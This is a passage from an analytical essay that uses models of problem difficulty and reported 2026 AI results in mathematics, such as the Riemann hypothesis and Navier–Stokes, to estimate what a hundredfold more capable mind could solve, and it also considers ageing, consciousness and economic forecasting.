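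When experts do little better than beginners, either most of their error is unavoidable or they have missed useful patterns, and their record alone doesn't show which. Weather forecasting, for example, relied largely on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

In research, greater ability seems to keep improving results at least up to the top of the human range. Sotala cites a long-running American study of people who scored in the top 1 percent on ability tests when young. Of those in the highest quarter of this group, 3 percent later got permanent posts at one of the country's top 50 universities, compared with 0.4 percent of those in the lowest quarter. If the ablest people had already reached a ceiling, we would expect these rates to be similar. Other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, and the study doesn't show what would happen far above the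 human range.

### Everyday work

Most work is not research, and many practical tasks are more like draughts. Competent people are already almost perfect at tasks such as entering the right amount on an invoice, getting a bus to each stop safely and on time, and handing over the right pills at a pharmacy. If a bookkeeper makes five mistakes in 1,000 invoices, even a perfect mind can correct only those five.

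A mind 100 times more capable than a human could still do a bookkeeper's 40-hour week in 24 minutes, if it never had to wait for anyone. Making fewer mistakes can also matter a great deal, especially in a pharmacist's work. But if most of the economy consists of tasks like these, much of the benefit of greater intelligence will be lower costs, and customers will hardly notice a difference in the results.

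This is a good argument against assuming that a better mind would do every job much better. It is weaker evidence that greater intelligence would change little, because progress on one open-ended problem can make whole categories of routine work unnecessary. For example, about three in ten patients with the most common form of smallpox died even with excellent nursing. Better nursing could have saved some of them, but vaccination eliminated the disease and, with it, the need for smallpox nursing.

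## How many unsolved problems a hundredfold mind would solve

Ending a disease requires new ideas, and nobody can say in advance how much work they will take. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt looked for a way to estimate the chance of solving a problem whose difficulty is unknown. His examples of such problems include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

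### An even spread of difficulty

Someone who has no idea how hard a problem is can't say whether it would take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 years of one researcher's time. Cotton-Barratt's model therefore treats every tenfold range as equally likely, so a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000.

Suppose the difficulties of a set of problems run from a to b in this way. If each problem gets R researcher-years of work, the share that people solve is

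log(R/a) / log(b/a)

Multiplying R by ten always adds the same amount to this share. If b is ten billion times a, the difficulties cover ten orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase in effort solves another tenth of the problems. A hundredfold increase therefore solves another fifth. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extended the model from single problems to whole fields of research.

According to the Global Priorities Project version of the argument, the even spread can't go on forever because it would not then be a probability distribution, so one has to choose a plausible range. A factor of 100 solves 40 percent of the problems if they cover five orders of magnitude, but only 10 percent if they cover twenty.

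Problems may also cluster. The table shows three made-up sets of 1,000 open problems, sorted by how many times the present effort each would take:

| Spread of difficulty | Up to 10 times | 10 to 100 times | Over 100 times | Solved by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, over ten orders of magnitude | 100 | 100 | 800 | 200 |
| Mostly just out of reach | 500 | 250 | 250 | 750 |
| Mostly far out of reach | 5 | 5 | 990 | 10 |

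Unsolved problems could cluster just beyond our current abilities or far beyond them. Researchers tend to ask questions that arise from their latest results, so many unsolved problems may be only slightly too hard. But researchers also solve the easiest problems first, which leaves the much harder ones. Sometimes we know part of what a solution would cost. Doubling a worldwide vaccination campaign's budget from $1 million would achieve almost nothing, while doubling it from $100 billion might decide whether the campaign succeeds.

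*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes an alternative model based on how much work people have already put into a problem without solving it. The chance that the problem needs more than x times that work is 1/x^α, where α has to be estimated. If α is 1, doubling the work solves half of the problems and a factor of 100 solves 99 percent. If α is 0.05, a factor of 100 solves 21 percent, about the same as in the even spread. Estimating α from solved problems would give too optimistic a figure, because those problems were probably easier than the ones still open.

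### One mind or a whole field

The factor of 100 in these models multiplies all the work on a problem. A single hundredfold mind adds 100 researcher-years each year, which is a huge increase for a neglected problem and a tiny one for a famous problem. The next table assumes that work adds up perfectly and that the remaining difficulty covers ten orders of magnitude:

| Researcher-years already spent | Total after one year of a hundredfold mind | Chance of a solution that year |
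|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 20% |
| 100 | 200 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 0.04% |

The model also implies that such a mind should spread its effort across many problems. If it spent the year on one problem from the first row, it would have a 20 percent chance of solving it. If it gave one researcher-year to each of 100 such problems, it would have a 3 percent chance with each and would solve about three on average. Solving a fifth of the famous problems as well would require the whole field to become 100 times more productive.

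### When ideas matter more than effort

A difference in quality could make the model's estimate too high or too low. Suppose a proof depends on a chain of correct choices, with ten plausible options at each step. A million attempts can cover every chain of six steps, and 100 million can cover every chain of eight. A thinker who can rule out eight of the ten options at each step can cover chains of 19 steps with only a million attempts, so good judgment helps far more here than making 100 times as many attempts.

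Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers lines of inquiry that differ in promise by many orders of magnitude. If the best line provides 90 percent of the possible progress, the next 9 percent and the third 0.9 percent, a mind that has followed all three can gain only the remaining 0.1 percent, however much more work it does.

When an approach fails, researchers rarely know whether the idea was bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this uncertainty with a problem-solver who divides a fixed amount of effort between thinking of new approaches and pursuing existing ones.

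### OpenAI's October release

Recent AI results give some evidence of how difficulty is distributed in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers form 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9 percent.

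The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. They also report that OpenAI considers 63 percent of the 372 problems fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27 percent of the 372.

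One of the problems asks how many colors it takes to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one meter apart have the same color. Mathematicians knew the answer was five, six or seven. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that five colors aren't enough, which leaves six or seven. This is progress, but whether it counts as a solution is partly a matter of taste.

Companies usually announce their successes without the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that this makes it difficult to tell how common such results are among problems that matter. OpenAI did provide the number of attempts, but the success rate also depends on which problems one chooses. In an earlier announcement, the rate was 45 percent.

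The roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve may not be far beyond its ability. The three-hour figure is an average for the results, so we don't know how long the model worked on the failures. We also can't tell from a single success rate how quickly success rises with effort. A better test would be to give the model 100 times as much computing for the failed problems. If difficulty is spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude, it should solve about 800 more. If it solved 2,000 more, or only 20, that would mean the problems are clustered around certain levels of difficulty.

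Work on the permanent, the calculation behind VP ≠ VNP, shows how quickly a full result can follow a partial one. One measure of the permanent's difficulty is the size of the grid needed to write the permanent of an n-by-n grid as a determinant. Aaronson lists a proof in the October release that the number of rows must grow at least as fast as n³, while the best earlier bound was n². The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came seven weeks later. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that they imply the size must grow faster than any power of n, so the October bound was not the limit of what AI could do.

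### A third of the most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 people and AI systems had resolved. The count was 32 in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. So the pace rose from less than one problem a year to the equivalent of 64, at least 70 times the earlier average.

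If these 100 problems were spread evenly in difficulty over ten orders of magnitude, solving 32 would take about a 1,600-fold increase in effort. Nobody has measured how much the effort rose. It could have risen that much, since AI companies can run many copies of a model at once. The problems could also have been closer to being solved than people thought, or the models could have produced better ideas.

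The ranking may favor problems that were within reach. Mathematicians write more about a problem when they can prove parts of it or use it in other work, and less when nobody knows how to start. The pace may also slow. If AI has brought a one-time increase in total effort, it will quickly solve the problems that the increase puts within reach, and the next batch will require another large increase.

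Famous problems don't seem to have been much harder for AI. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 problems in mathematics. Language models produced that ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), by comparing the importance of problems in pairs. Even if OpenAI's model attempted all 500, it got results on 18 percent of them, twice its overall rate. But important problems aren't necessarily difficult, and language models may favor problems with a large literature that they have learned from.

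Counterexamples, which trial and error can sometimes produce, were a minority of these AI results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's release, they made up 21 percent.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use every day, describe how fluids such as water and air move. For nearly two centuries, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time, until OpenAI's model settled the question in 88 hours.

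If a single hundredfold mind had done this, its 88 hours would have equaled 8,800 hours of an able researcher's work, or a little over four years full-time. Mathematicians had spent far longer than that on the problem. But elapsed time doesn't measure effort when many copies of a model work at once. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents. If that many had worked for all 88 hours, they would have done about 440 years of full-time work, and the result would look much less like a sudden leap in ability.

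### The Riemann hypothesis and Siegel zeros

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it by comparing the primes to numbers chosen at random. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, one could calculate how many primes to expect up to n. The hypothesis implies that the true count never differs from this estimate by much more than √n. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The estimate is too high by only about 38,000, while √n is a million.

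OpenAI's October release contained a weaker version, with an error of at most roughly n^(7/8). For a trillion, that allows an error of about 32 billion, nearly as large as the count itself. It was still a great advance, because nobody had previously proved a bound with any fixed power of n below 1. Aaronson thinks it already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. OpenAI has also said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

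On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's internal models had proved the full hypothesis in a generalized form. The machine-checked proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person who wrote 100 lines every working day would need about 700 years to write it, while a hundredfold mind would need seven. Some problems may be out of human reach only because the work is this long, and a factor of 100 would directly help with those.

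Siegel zeros were a different kind of obstacle. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and in the long run each ending is equally common. The same is true if you divide primes by any other number and sort them by remainder. A Siegel zero, also called a Landau–Siegel zero, would be an exception that kept the primes badly unbalanced for a very long time before they evened out. Nobody believed they existed, but number theorists had to allow for them in many theorems. OpenAI ruled them out along the way in its 199-page October paper, and there is now also a short proof about them.

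A short proof suggests that the problem was hard because the right approach was hard to find, not because the work was long. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Even the full hypothesis may have a shorter proof than it seems to need. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed to an announcement that a person might have proved it several months earlier, in about 2 percent of the pages. If many famous problems are like this, researcher-years are a misleading measure of difficulty, because a thousand people can all miss an approach that a better thinker would see in an afternoon.

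### Solved but not understood

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to counting such results as solutions and call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticized and simplified its proof, and that mass-produced proofs use up the attention this requires.

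Their concern about attention is reasonable. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI, though she thought there was a lot to learn from it. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

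But an unreadable proof can still be correct. According to Aaronson, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted by late November, though several without one had failed. He expects mathematicians will need years to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in their own terms. A hundredfold mind could write better explanations than these AI systems do, but people would still read them at human speed. The number of problems solved would therefore grow much faster than human understanding.

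### Why these systems are not hundredfold minds

An AI system can be superhuman at one kind of work and mediocre at another. djbinder calls the best systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, but Moshkovitz describes the write-up of the Unique Games proof as poor.

Mathematics is unusually convenient for AI because a program can check a proof. But nobody can write a program that recognizes an important finding, so systems that excel at proofs may be much weaker at choosing questions or judging which results matter.

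A hundredfold mind, by contrast, has all the abilities of a good researcher, including that kind of judgment, so the results of 2026 are better evidence about the problems than about such a mind. They make it less likely that most open problems in mathematics are far out of reach, at least for minds that can produce and check many ideas. They are much weaker evidence about problems where checking an idea takes a laboratory, or where nobody agrees on what would count as an answer.

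### P versus NP

Settling P versus NP requires no experiments, so a hundredfold mind could use its whole advantage. No one has yet found an idea that gets around the known barriers. If, for illustration, people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years on the problem, the even-spread model gives one such mind a 0.04 percent chance of solving it within a year and about a 0.4 percent chance within ten.

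Those figures are probably too low, because the model leaves out progress on related problems. Researchers had treated VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and the methods that proved it may also help prove P ≠ NP. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson called P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics, but he also wondered how much longer it would remain unsolved.

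### The other Millennium problems

P versus NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each. Grigori Perelman solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s, and AI systems have now settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Besides P versus NP, three still appear to be open.

The closest may be the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. It concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5 and fractional solutions such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. The conjecture relates how plentiful such solutions are to how a certain function behaves at a single point. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese report on the October release, describes a partial proof. Multiplying y² in any equation of this type by different whole numbers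 gives a family of variants, and the proof covers "almost all" of the variants in every family. It had no Lean version at the time.

"Almost all" can still leave out infinitely many cases. For instance, almost all whole numbers are not perfect squares, yet there are infinitely many squares. A complete proof would have to deal with every exception, and nobody knows whether that is a small part of the work or most of it.

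The other two are the Hodge conjecture, about which features of geometric shapes can be described with polynomial equations, and the Yang–Mills problem, which is to find a rigorous version of a theory that physicists already use for the forces between particles. Like P versus NP, both could be solved by thought alone. If mathematicians in general became 100 times more productive, each of the four would have about a 20 percent chance of being solved under the even spread, and at least one solution would be more likely than not.

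Some problems are solved by proving that what people wanted is impossible. In another result from the October release, an AI system proved that no algorithm can tell, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question grew out of a list of problems David Hilbert drew up in 1900. The proof means that no mind that works by computation, however capable, could answer it for every equation.

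### Quantum gravity

A hundredfold mind might well write down a complete and consistent theory of quantum gravity, since that is mostly mathematics. To find out whether the theory is true, it would need evidence.

The Large Hadron Collider took about 14 years from approval to its first beam. A mind that works 100 times faster could design a successor in weeks, but people would still have to dig the tunnel and make the magnets. A test that required less construction would shorten the wait. There is no guarantee, but the mind might also discover that only one consistent theory fits what physicists already know, in which case it would need little further evidence.

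### Ageing

The lifespans of animals and people limit how fast research on ageing can go. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so ten lifespan studies in a row take at least 20 years, even if the scientists spend no time thinking between them. To learn whether a drug taken at 50 helps people reach 100, researchers have to wait 50 years or rely on an earlier sign of success, which may be misleading.

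Modest treatments would fall far short of ending ageing. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years, so a treatment that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years of life. Even a 100-fold reduction, which is 6.6 halvings, would add about 53.

A hundredfold mind could help a great deal with ageing. It could test many treatments at once, search existing data for reliable early signs that a treatment works, and work out which kinds of damage matter most. Real progress within a decade or two seems plausible. But a proven cure would take a long time even if the mind had the right idea on its first day, because nobody can quickly prove that people live to 150.

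### Consciousness

Nobody agrees on what would count as a solution to the problem of consciousness. Scientists can find out which brain activity goes with which experience by asking people what they notice. Faster thinking and better experiments would help with this part of the problem, which resembles ordinary science. But a theory that predicts every report correctly may still not explain why there is any experience at all.

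It is unclear how anyone could test a theory of consciousness on a being whose reports we don't trust, such as an octopus or a computer program. Two theories could give the same results for every awake adult but different results for an octopus. More intelligence doesn't supply a test, though it might produce an argument so good that people stop wanting one. It might also show that the question was confused from the start. If human minds can't form the necessary concepts at all, as McGinn suspected, a mind of the same kind that was 100 times more capable would fail too.

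### Long-range economic forecasts

An economy that grows by 1 percent a year is 35 percent larger after 30 years, and one that grows by 3 percent is 143 percent larger. To judge which is more likely, a forecaster has to predict, among other things, which technologies people will invent. Predicting an invention in detail is nearly the same as inventing it. A hundredfold mind could do this in some cases, but it would then change the economy it was trying to forecast.

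Much of the error in forecasts can't be removed, because wars, elections and epidemics add events whose causes don't exist yet. Forecasts also affect what they predict. If everyone believes house prices will fall next year, people will try to sell now, and prices will fall this year instead. When several hundredfold minds trade in the same market, each has to predict the others, and none can count on being cleverer than the rest.

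A hundredfold mind could probably estimate the odds of economic outcomes more accurately than today's economists, who have few past cases to learn from and often disagree about what caused them. It could also find policies that work across many possible futures. But it couldn't reliably predict the size of the economy in 2056, however fast it thought.
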